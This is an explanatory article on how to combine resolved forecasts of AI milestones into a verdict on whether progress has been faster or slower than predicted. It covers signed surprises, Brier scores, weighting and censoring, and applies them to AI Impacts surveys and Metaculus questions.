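# Combining resolved forecasts of AI milestones to judge whether progress is faster or slower than predicted

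## How resolved questions become a verdict on pace

Since the mid-2010s, researchers, forecasting platforms and scenario writers have made many forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, or what effects they will have, by a given time. Some concern a milestone, meaning a stated level of capability or effect, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). Others concern an AI company's revenue or the level of risk that AI poses. Many of these forecasts had come due by late 2026, and people combine the results into one verdict on whether AI is progressing faster or slower than predicted.

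"Ahead" and "behind" are relative to what forecasters expected, so the verdict depends on their forecasts as much as on the technology. AI can improve at a record rate and still be judged slow if forecasters expected even faster progress. The verdict also depends on which questions are counted, how misses in months, percentage points and dollars are put on one scale, and whether a surprise in one direction cancels a surprise in the other. Meteorologists, economists and compilers of country rankings faced versions of these choices well before AI forecasts began to resolve, and most of the tools for making them come from those fields.

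### Three kinds of question

Questions on Metaculus, an online platform that scores forecasts from thousands of people, generally ask when an event will occur, what value a quantity will have by a date, or whether an event will happen by a date. For the same benchmark, a forecaster might estimate the date on which some model first scores 90%, the best score at the end of 2026, or the probability that a model reaches 90% before 2027. Forecasters spread probability over a range of possible answers for date and value questions, and give a single probability for yes/no questions.

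A question resolves when its outcome is known and a judge settles it under rules published in advance. A Metaculus value question about weekly US claims for unemployment benefit in July 2021 resolved at 395 thousand, the figure in the underlying statistics. A date question about the next international health emergency resolved as 23 July 2022, the day the World Health Organization declared one. A yes/no question on whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021 resolved No because the rate dropped below that level. Some outcomes fall outside a question's range. US core inflation in 2021 peaked above the 6.5% upper limit of one question, which resolved as "above 6.5".

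Other questions never yield a score, because Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened and annuls it when events overturn one of its assumptions. The scored questions are therefore only a subset of those asked, and this selection can bias the verdict. Timing can also bias it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline but can't resolve No until 2030. A tally of such questions before their deadlines includes the early Yeses but not the eventual Noes, which makes progress look fast. Date questions have a related problem called censoring, which means that until a milestone happens, nobody knows how far off the forecast will be.

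### Direction and percentile

The scorer has to set a direction for each question, meaning which outcomes count as faster progress than forecast and which as slower. A benchmark score above the forecast or a milestone reached before its forecast date counts as faster, but for an error rate or the cost of running a model of a given ability, a value below the forecast does. A Yes usually means faster progress, but for a question such as "Will the current record still stand in December?", a No does. A forecast of how many people worry about AI has no obvious direction, and a scorer who assigns one after seeing the outcome can influence the result.

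The scorer next converts each outcome to a common unit, because benchmark points, months and dollars can't be added together. The unit is the outcome's percentile in the forecaster's distribution, which is the probability that the forecaster put on that value or anything lower. If the forecaster put 85% of the probability on scores up to 72, and the best model scored 72, the percentile is 0.85. This conversion is called the probability integral transform, and *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) traces it back at least to 1933. The percentile becomes the question's score, p, except that for dates the scorer subtracts it from 1, because earlier dates mean faster progress. A milestone that arrives at the 10th percentile of the forecast dates therefore gets p = 0.90. On every question, a p close to 1 then means that progress was faster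 than forecast, and a p close to 0 means that it was slower.

A small rescaling puts the sign in plain view. The signed surprise is

s = 2p − 1

and it runs from −1 (as slow as the forecast allowed) through 0 (exactly on the forecaster's median) to +1 (as fast as the forecast allowed). It is a signed error, with plus for faster and minus for slower, measured against the forecaster's own stated uncertainty. A result five points above the median is a large surprise if the forecaster claimed to know the score to within two points, and a small one if the forecast spanned thirty.

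The unit barely distinguishes between extreme outcomes. An outcome at the 99th percentile scores +0.98, and one far beyond anything the forecaster thought possible scores +1. The unit also requires a full distribution. If a forecaster gives only "2029", the scorer can calculate a direction and an error in years, but not a percentile. Ranking the outcome among many people's single guesses doesn't solve this, because that ranking reflects how much the people disagree, and a group can agree closely while every member is very unsure.

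Yes/no questions need one more step, because each outcome covers a range of percentiles. Suppose Yes is the fast answer and the forecaster gives it probability q. Then No covers the percentiles from 0 to 1 − q, and Yes covers those from 1 − q to 1. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) handle this by drawing a random point within the range. A scorer who wants a fixed answer can use the midpoint instead. The signed surprise is then the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability, which is 1 − q after a Yes and −q after a No. An event with a forecast probability of 20% contributes +0.8 if it happens and −0.2 if it does not. If one of five such events happens, as expected, their contributions sum to zero.

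### What a calibrated forecaster would score

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives the general idea that outcomes should look like random draws from the forecast distributions. If they do, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half above 0.5. The signed surprises then spread evenly between −1 and +1, with an average of 0 and an average size, ignoring the sign, of 0.5.

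A good forecaster should not aim for zero on the second figure, because outcomes that always landed on the median would show that the forecaster had claimed far too much uncertainty. For yes/no questions scored at the midpoint, the expected absolute surprise is 2q(1 − q), which reaches 0.5 only when q is 50% and is 0.18 when q is 10%. A scorecard that mixes question types should therefore not use 0.5 as the benchmark for all of them.

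The distribution of the percentiles is more informative than either average. Gneiting and colleagues plot it as a histogram. A U shape, with outcomes crowding both ends, often means that the forecasts were too narrow; a hump in the middle means that they were too wide; a slope from one side to the other indicates bias. Gneiting and Ranjan summarize the first two cases with the variance of the percentiles, which is 1/12 for a calibrated forecaster, larger when forecasts are too narrow and smaller when they are too wide. The slope matters most for a verdict on pace, because a U shape shows that the forecasters were overconfident but not whether AI progress is faster or slower than they predicted.

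### A worked example

Suppose four invented questions have resolved, and each is flipped where necessary so that a high percentile means fast progress. A coding benchmark score lands at percentile 0.95, an AI company's revenue at 0.85, a late household-robot milestone at 0.10, and a mathematics score at the median, 0.50. Their signed surprises are +0.9, +0.7, −0.8 and 0.

The usual way to combine the surprises is a weighted mean. Each question gets a weight w for how much it counts toward the verdict, and the net surprise is the sum of w·s divided by the sum of w. With equal weights that gives (0.9 + 0.7 − 0.8 + 0)/4 = +0.2, or "somewhat faster than forecast". The robot's delay cancels half of the combined surprise from coding and revenue, an effect called netting. The mean absolute surprise, which ignores the signs, is 2.4/4 = 0.6, a little above the 0.5 for a calibrated forecaster.

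Four questions are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the questions independent, the net surprise would be at least 0.2 away from zero by chance about half the time. The typical chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, from 0.29 with four to 0.06 with a hundred. It shrinks less if the questions are correlated.

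The same four numbers can also be summarized by their median or by a count of signs. The median signed surprise is +0.35, halfway between the two middle values, and the count is two fast, one slow and one neutral. The mean, median and count all indicate fast progress here, but they can differ. Suppose five questions came in at +0.2 and two at −0.9. The median is +0.2 and the count is five to two for fast, but the mean is −0.11 because the two large disappointments outweigh the five mild surprises. The count ignores the size of each surprise and the median ignores most of it. This keeps a single freak result from distorting either summary, but it also means that a few very important results can have little effect on them.

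Someone who thinks robots matter more than another benchmark might double or triple the weight of the robot question and leave the other weights unchanged.

| Rule | Robot question has weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean of s | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Weighted median of s | +0.35 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Fast minus slow, weighted count | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weighted mean of absolute s | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

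At double weight the verdict is "exactly on pace", and at triple weight it is "slower than forecast", even though the outcomes are the same. The mean absolute surprise barely changes, because the robot question was about as surprising as the coding and revenue questions, but in the opposite direction.

### Bias and inaccuracy

Bias is the tendency of forecasts to miss in one direction, and inaccuracy is the typical size of the misses. A verdict that progress is faster or slower than predicted resembles a finding of bias. Weather services have long reported the two separately. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide under the World Meteorological Organization, gives an example of ten temperature forecasts, six too warm and four too cold, with a mean error of 0.8 degrees and a mean absolute error of 2.8 degrees. The mean error alone would make the forecaster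 look much better than the mean absolute error warrants, and the guide notes that a bad forecast can have a perfect mean error if its errors offset each other. Economists also separate the two measures. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) lists average error beside average absolute error, and finds that most of the agency's forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation were close to centred, while those of interest rates and wage growth were too high.

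For yes/no questions the standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squares over both answers, so the original score ran from 0 to 2; the version now common for yes/no questions runs from 0 to 1. Squaring the gap removes its sign, so forecasts that are too low can score the same as forecasts that are too high. In Brier's own illustration it rained on three occasions out of ten. On the modern scale a forecaster who gave 30% every time scores 0.21, while one who gave 20% every time and one who gave 40% every time both score 0.22. If the events were AI milestones instead of rain, progress would have been faster than the 20% forecaster predicted and slower than the 40% forecaster predicted. A bad Brier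 score for AI forecasts is therefore evidence that people predicted badly, but not of which way they were wrong.

The signed average fails in the opposite way. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of five milestones and 10% to each of five others, and only the five unlikely ones happen. The average probability was 50% and half of the milestones happened, so the net surprise is zero. Yet the Brier score is 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for someone who answered 50% throughout. A net surprise of zero establishes only that the average forecast matches the overall frequency, which Resin and colleagues call marginal calibration. They show that for yes/no outcomes this is strictly weaker than full calibration, in which 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time and 10% forecasts 10% of the time.

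Reporting both averages is a clear improvement, but errors in different forecasts can still cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster, invented by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student centres every forecast too high, another centres every forecast too low, and the third gets the centre right but makes the range too wide. The first two students' outcomes fall too often near the ends of the percentile scale and the third's too often near the middle, so the pooled percentiles are almost perfectly even. In 10,000 simulated forecasts, the central 50% ranges contained the outcome 50.9% of the time. Net surprise and mean absolute surprise would both look excellent, although every forecast had the wrong centre or too wide a range. A panel could pass in the same way if it predicted progress that was too slow in coding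 and too fast in robotics, and gave ranges that were too wide for everything else. The scorer can detect these errors only by scoring each student or subject separately.

### Weights, and when a slow result may offset a fast one

Compilers of country rankings use the same weighted sum. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, because it treats every item as worth the same. It can also weight categories unequally, since a category with eight questions counts four times as much as a category with two. Two questions that track the same thing count it twice, which is why Metaculus typically changes a question's weight in a tournament when it is highly correlated with others.

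The handbook shows how much the choice of weights can matter, using an index of technological achievement built from eight indicators. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights, but second with weights derived from experts' pairwise comparisons, which give technology exports and university education more than a fifth of the total each. The OECD recommends that compilers publish their choices, then test whether the result holds when they vary the weights, drop items or add them up differently. For the four invented AI questions, that test would show that the verdict stays "faster than forecast" as long as the robot question counts for less than twice as much as each of the others.

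Weights in a sum also set a rate of exchange between its components, which their users may not intend. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four social and economic indicators and another scores 6, 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights the two tie, though life in them would be very different. OECD uses the term compensability for this property, where a surplus on one indicator makes up for a deficit on another. One remedy for rankings is to multiply the scores and take the fourth root, which gives the uneven country 2.14 and the even one 6. This remedy does not carry over well to pace, because the geometric mean penalises low values. That makes sense when a low value means poor schools or dirty air, but on a pace scale it only means slow progress, and there is no reason for slow surprises to count for more than fast ones.

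Netting early results against late ones is legitimate if the questions are all noisy readings of one underlying rate of progress. A late robotics milestone and an early coding score are then errors around the same quantity, and an average should cancel them. The case for netting is much weaker if the questions concern things that matter separately. Slow progress on household robots, for example, does not make cyberattacks less worrying to a government. The OECD advises against letting results offset each other where the goals are equally legitimate and important in their own right. The WMO raises a similar concern about measurement in meteorology, warning that pooling unlike cases can mask differences in performance and bias the result towards whatever the sample contains most of. It advises splitting the cases into reasonably similar groups, while keeping enough in each group to trust the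 numbers. AI scorecards often have a few dozen questions at most, so keeping the groups large enough is hard, and a scorer may have to choose between a net figure that mixes unlike things and separate figures that are mostly noise.

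## Surveys of AI researchers: milestone dates forecast from 2016 to 2024

A 2016 survey of AI researchers produced some of the earliest AI forecasts that could later be checked in large numbers. The research project AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey is best known for its forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, but it also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant, winning the World Series of Poker, writing simple Python code and proving publishable theorems.

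Some respondents gave the number of years until each task would be feasible with a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. This definition suits forecasts of capability alone, but it makes the questions hard to resolve, because a lab may never attempt a task that it could easily do.

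### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In February 2023 a researcher scored all 32 forecasts and posted the results on an online forum. The researcher used only the answers given as dates, because none of the deadlines in the other version had passed, and took the median answer at each probability. For laundry, the medians were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. The survey was then about six and a half years old. The researcher compared what AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for 5.5 years, because a task that was feasible by then should have been done, or at least doable, a year later.

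That comparison needs a probability at 5.5 years, but the survey gives only three points on each curve, so the scorer rounded down to the nearest one. For example, writing a high school history essay that would get high marks had a 10% chance at 2 years and a 50% chance at 7, so the scorer used 10%. The scorer also used 10% for milestones with less than a 10% chance.

| Forecast probability at 5.5 years | Milestones | Judged met |
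|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the ten milestones judged met involved language or code: transcribing speech, sorting long lists, writing simple Python, answering three kinds of factual question and explaining moves in a game. The other three were grouping unfamiliar images, making a video of a scene from a new angle, and playing poker. The Brier score was 0.21, and about 70% of the total penalty came from the six milestones that were entered as 10% likely but were met.

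The scorer then tested whether the experts had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall by lengthening or shortening every forecast wait by the same factor. Making the waits 1.5 times longer raised the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, and making them 1.5 times shorter raised it to 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 for longer waits and 0.24 for shorter ones. The original dates scored better than all four alternatives, which suggests that the experts had the general pace about right. The margin may be smaller than it looks, because applying the same rounding to the scorer's published medians and verdicts again gives 0.21 for the original dates, but only 0.24 and 0.25 for the two larger shifts.

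The scorer also took the results as weak evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest, because a single random shuffle of the forecasts among the milestones scored 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and giving every milestone the same 29% chance would have scored 0.22. By that standard, the experts were about right on how many milestones would be reached but had little success predicting which ones.

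The score also depends heavily on the verdicts, which the scorer called somewhat subjective, giving a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 milestones met. Commenters disputed several. Some argued that the Python milestone was unmet because its terms allowed the system only a specification and a few examples, while real coding models had trained on large amounts of existing code. They objected similarly to the sorting milestone, which concerned a particular kind of neural network. One commenter thought it obvious that chatbots could already write a good school essay. The scorer reversed two verdicts, changing the video game StarCraft to unmet and explaining game moves to met, and the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. Reversing the verdict on one milestone forecast at 10% moves the score by 0.025, about as much as some of the shifts did.

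Another commenter pointed out that checking what labs had done is stricter than checking what they could have done, and the scorer agreed. For example, the experts had given a 90% chance that AI would beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds within six years. AI had not done so, apparently because no lab had seriously tried. The verdicts therefore tend to make progress look slow.

### Expected and observed counts

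The result that readers are most likely to remember is a count: the experts expected 9 milestones to have happened, and 10 had. An expected count is the sum of the probabilities. If milestone i has probability pᵢ,

expected count = Σ pᵢ

For this purpose the scorer estimated each probability by eye instead of rounding down, giving four milestones 5%, fourteen 15%, six 30%, five 55%, two 80% and one 90%. These probabilities add up to 9.35. Interpolating linearly between the survey's points gives almost the same total, 9.2.

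Even perfectly calibrated forecasts would rarely match their expected count exactly. If the milestones are independent, the variance of the count is

variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

which is largest for milestones near 50% and almost zero for those that are nearly certain either way. Here it comes to 4.9, so the standard deviation is 2.2 milestones. The observed count was 0.65 above the expected one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in five, and would put the count anywhere from 5 to 13 about 95% of the time. A gap of one milestone is no evidence that progress was faster than forecast. It is also poor evidence that progress was exactly on pace, because a moderate bias in either direction could easily have given the same count.

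The assumption of independence is probably too strong, because one advance in language models can meet several milestones at once. If every pair of milestones had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation would double to 4.4.

The result depends more on how the scorer fills the gaps between the survey's three points than on the one-milestone difference. Under the rounding used for the Brier score, the expected count is 6.8 and the standard deviation is 2.0. Ten or more milestones would then happen by chance only about 9% of the time, and a reader could fairly say that progress had been somewhat faster than forecast. The estimates by eye are better because rounding down discards probability that the experts assigned.

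The total also nets two opposite errors. The scorer noted that AI had moved faster than the experts predicted in text and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. With probabilities read off straight lines, the split looks like this:

| Milestones | Number | Expected | Judged met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game playing and robotics | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| All others | 22 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Total | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

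The forecast for each group is off by more than two standard deviations. The groups were chosen after the outcomes were known, which exaggerates the contrast between them, and some of the shortfall in the first row comes from games that no one attempted. Even so, the experts were roughly right about the total and much less accurate about each group.

### Milestones that have not happened yet

The count includes the 22 milestones that had not happened. Leaving them out would badly bias a measure of errors in years, even though they have no arrival date to compare with the forecast. A small invented example shows why.

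Suppose a forecaster predicts six milestones and gives each the same distribution: a one in three chance of arriving within 7 years, an even chance within 10, a two in three chance within 13 and near certainty within 20. The milestones actually arrive after 4, 6, 9, 11, 14 and 16 years. Measured against the median of 10 years, the errors are +6, +4, +1, −1, −4 and −6 years, where a positive error means the milestone arrived early. The errors sum to zero, so the forecaster has no bias on average.

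A scorer who looks after 7 years sees only the first two milestones, which arrived 6 and 4 years early, and finds that milestones come 5 years early on average. The other four are censored, meaning that they have not happened by the time of scoring. The scorer knows only that each will be less than 3 years early, and possibly very late. After 13 years, two more have arrived and the average falls to 2.5 years early. It reaches zero only when the last milestone has happened.

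| Years since forecast | Arrived | Average error of those that arrived | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 years early | 2 |
| 13 | 4 | 2.5 years early | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The last column contains the correction. The scorer includes all six milestones and uses the probability the forecaster gave each of arriving by the scoring date, instead of measuring how early the arrivals were. After 7 years that probability is one third for each milestone. The two that arrived each contribute 1 − 1/3 = +2/3, the four that did not each contribute −1/3, and the sum is zero. An unmet milestone counts against fast progress in proportion to how likely the forecaster thought it was to arrive by then.

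To estimate how many years faster or slower than predicted progress has been, a scorer can fit a model to both the milestones that have been met and those that haven't. The model is fitted using the probability that each met milestone would arrive on its actual date and the probability that each unmet milestone would arrive after the scoring date. Leaving out the unmet milestones discards the evidence that progress is slower than predicted.

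The 2016 forecasts show the same pattern. Of the ten milestones judged met, six had a median of 10 years and arrived several years early. The experts look much too cautious if judged by those ten alone. Four of the other 22 had already reached their median date: StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The other 18 were not yet due and could still turn out early or late. The same bias affects Metaculus date questions about AI and tallies that count forecasts with a future deadline as soon as AI beats them.

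### How later rounds moved the dates

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with almost identical questions. A different team had surveyed a similar population in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers with those from 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that this team reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so the 2019 dates are not strictly comparable with those from the other rounds. The 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates for two versions of human-level AI: machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and machines that could do so in every occupation.

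| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents gave AI even odds of being able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Respondents had evidently seen faster progress than they expected between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. But these revisions are changes of opinion, and neither milestone has resolved. Answers to two nearly equivalent questions in the same survey differed by about 70 years, which is a reason not to treat either date as precise.

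Forecasts for the narrower milestones moved less. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. But in the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016, 15 had moved later and 3 had moved earlier.

Some of that delay may come from the questionnaire. AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, including any that AI could arguably do already, and asked how many years remained. Respondents who had not heard that a task was done would give a future date. A commenter on the 2023 scoring noted that experts in the 2022 survey put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT met a few months later and at least one that AI had clearly met before the survey went out. The commenter concluded that the good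 result for 2016 might have been luck. Another possible explanation for the 2022 answers is that respondents did not know about recent results, which would make the later rounds a poor guide to the pace of progress whether or not the 2016 result was luck.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were given a probability and asked for a date put even odds on machines doing every task within 17 years. When respondents were instead given a date and asked for a probability, their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and weight the two equally. The scorer of the 2016 milestones used only the form that asks for a date, which tends to give earlier forecasts. Including the other form would probably have lowered the expected number of milestones met and made progress look faster.

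The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement. The year when the average curve crosses 50% may differ from the median respondent's 50% year, so small differences between dates from different analyses mean little.

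### The mathematics milestone

One milestone in the later surveys was solving a famous open problem in mathematics. In the 2023 wording, the AI system receives a set of questions that mathematicians have long failed to answer, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 27 years, or by around 2050, the longest forecast for any of the 39 tasks in that round.

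AI Impacts asked researchers its questions again in December 2024 and published the results, from 1,580 respondents, in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median forecast for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in the same month the survey was published: the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Formal validation of that result could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

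Solving any one problem on the list is enough for the milestone, so the Navier–Stokes result is directly relevant. If the 2024 round kept the 2023 wording, a strict scorer would still have to check how much mathematicians contributed after setting the task. However, the definition of feasibility requires only that a leading lab could have reached the milestone within a year, which puts its date before September 2026.

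If the result stands, the forecast missed by about 27 years. A simple count records that as one fast outcome, but other rules weight it very differently. The table compares it with a hypothetical milestone that forecasters expected in 3 years but arrived in 1.5. The signed surprises are calculated from the dates on the assumption that each forecaster saw the same chance of success every year until the milestone happened.

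| Measure | Mathematics problem | Invented milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Count of fast outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| Years early | 27 | 1.5 |
| Times the forecast wait was halved | 4 | 1 |
| Signed surprise | +0.92 | +0.41 |

The mathematics forecast missed by 18 times as many years as the other one, so it could determine by itself whether a whole scorecard's average comes out early or late. If nine other milestones each arrived two years late, the average of all ten would still be almost a year early. But counting only how many milestones came early or late would leave out that the researchers expected to wait 29 years for something that took less than two.

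How much weight the mathematics problem should get depends on whether the forecasts are being checked for bias or inaccuracy. A check for bias should count it once, because it is a single event and weak evidence of whether forecasts for robots or revenue are also too slow. The size of the miss matters when measuring inaccuracy, and the ratio of forecast wait to actual wait is a fairer measure than the difference in years. Forecasts made decades ahead are very imprecise, as the gap between 17 and 34 years for the same question shows. A ratio still registers the miss as extreme without letting it outweigh everything else. The same advance in AI mathematics should also not be counted more than once, although it bears on a separate milestone in the 2023 survey, routinely proving publishable theorems, which was given a 50% chance of being reached within 22 years.

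Other forecasters missed by less, or at least less lopsidedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from 339 experts. Its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Helping is an easier test than solving a problem without human input, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable. The panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of its experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd had given 7% by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

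This miss could not have been foreseen from the 2023 scoring of the original survey. In 2016 the median respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems within 50 years, and of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, within 35. Neither had happened by February 2023, so both forecasts received a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01. Forecasts with a median of 15 years would have scored the same, provided the chance within 5.5 years was still no more than 10%.

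## Metaculus questions on AI, scored in 2021 and 2023

The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys answered a questionnaire once, and a scorer had to decide years later which milestones AI had met. Metaculus publishes the rules for settling a question before anyone forecasts, and its users can revise their forecasts until the question closes. Users enter a probability or a distribution instead of trading contracts as they would on a prediction market, and the site combines their entries into one forecast. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, combining many views offsets individual biases. That works for errors that differ from person to person. If most users expect AI to move too fast or too slowly, the combined forecast has the same error, which can only be detected by scoring many resolved questions together.

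### The 2021 sample

In July 2021, a volunteer researcher used data on 259 Metaculus questions about AI to judge whether progress was faster or slower than predicted. For each question, the researcher took the community's forecast a quarter of the way from opening to closing. This counted every question once and excluded late forecasts, which users often make when the answer is already obvious. By that point, the median question had 39 forecasts on the main site and 12 in a separate AI section.

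The analysis covered 64 resolved questions, of which 7 had a date as the answer, 16 had a number and 41 had a yes or no. The researcher left out four other yes/no questions that had little to do with AI progress, such as whether a particular bot would win a tournament. Many overdue questions were also missing. The person who wrote many of them promised to resolve up to 40 within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later.

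Six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than forecast, five of them before the forecast's 25th percentile. The researcher set these results aside because the first long-range questions to resolve are mostly those that resolve earlier than forecast. Of all 41 date questions, resolved or not, the community had given 11 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Those forecasts implied between six and nine resolutions, but only four had resolved. Commenters thought that a fifth question should have resolved too.

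### Yes/no questions: fewer events than forecast

Most of the 41 yes/no questions asked whether some development would occur by a given date. The researcher reversed three that asked whether something would not happen, so that Yes always meant progress. The median forecasts added up to 17.5 expected Yeses, and 11 occurred. If the forecasts were right and the questions independent, the probability of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5%. The average signed surprise is (11 − 17.5)/41, or −0.16, which means progress was slower than forecast.

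The researcher called this weak evidence, with good reason. The more cautious forecasts, at the 25th percentile on each question, implied 13.7 Yeses on average, and if they were right, there was a 25% chance of 11 or fewer. The questions were probably also correlated, like the 2016 milestones. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair would raise the standard deviation of the number of Yeses from 2.9 to a little over 6, which is about the size of the shortfall. All the questions ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so they test expectations about the next few months much better than those about the next decade.

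The Brier score gave no hint of this shortfall. It was 0.2027, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities would expect 0.2032. To see how a bias can escape the score, take a question with forecast probability p and outcome o (1 or 0). Its squared error exceeds the error that a calibrated forecaster would expect by

(o − p)(1 − 2p)

When an event given a 30% probability fails to happen, the score is 0.12 lower than expected, which is better; at 70%, it is 0.28 higher, which is worse. Too many Noes therefore improve the score on unlikely events and worsen it on likely ones, and in this sample the two effects almost exactly cancelled. A forecaster who knew in advance that 27% of the events would happen, and gave 27% every time, would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community did with a separate forecast for each question.

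Some questions also resolved No for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. In some cases nobody seemed to have attempted the task. In another, a system met the technical specification, but its developers had not submitted the result to a journal, as the question required. Metaculus users had to forecast whether the question's rules would be met as well as how the technology would progress, and they seem to have underestimated how often such details lead to a No.

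### Numeric questions: errors that cancel

Of the 16 numeric questions, eight had outcomes faster than forecast and eight slower, so counting signs gives a net of zero. But only two outcomes fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecast distributions, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight.

| Where the outcome fell | Expected if calibrated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest quarter of the forecast | 4 | 6 |
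| Between the slowest quarter and the median | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the fastest quarter | 4 | 0 |
| Fastest quarter of the forecast | 4 | 8 |

If the questions are independent, each has an even chance of landing outside the middle half. The probability that 14 or more of the 16 do so is

(120 + 16 + 1)/2¹⁶ = 0.2%

where the three numbers in the bracket are the ways of choosing which 14, 15 or 16 questions land outside. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation. The forecasts were too narrow.

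The community's forecasts appear overconfident but show no clear bias. Placing each outcome in the middle of its quarter of the forecast distribution gives a net surprise of +0.06, a difference from zero that chance could easily explain. The mean absolute surprise is 0.69, against 0.5 for a calibrated forecaster, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large with 16 questions. If the errors followed a bell curve, the community's middle ranges would have needed to be about four times as wide to contain half of the outcomes. That factor is uncertain with so few questions, and ranges only a third wider would also be compatible with the result.

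The two outcomes inside the range both came from questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a given year, which can be predicted fairly well by extending a trend. One of the harder questions was how many machines would reach a certain speed on a supercomputer benchmark. Forecasters had to predict both the machines themselves and whether their owners would keep using the benchmark. On another question, bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics chips, and the result fell far outside the forecast.

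These 16 forecasts were poor, although it is fair to call them unbiased. The outcome almost always fell outside the range that the community had given a 50% chance of containing it. Someone planning around one of these forecasts, such as a company deciding how much computing power to buy, would not have been helped by an equally bad forecast on another question that missed in the opposite direction.

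The even split is also weak evidence about the pace of progress. Eight fast results out of 16 are compatible with a long-run share of fast results anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, so progress could have been clearly faster or clearly slower than the community generally expected. The split does count against a large error shared by all the questions, because if AI as a whole had moved much faster than forecast, most of the large misses should have been on the fast side.

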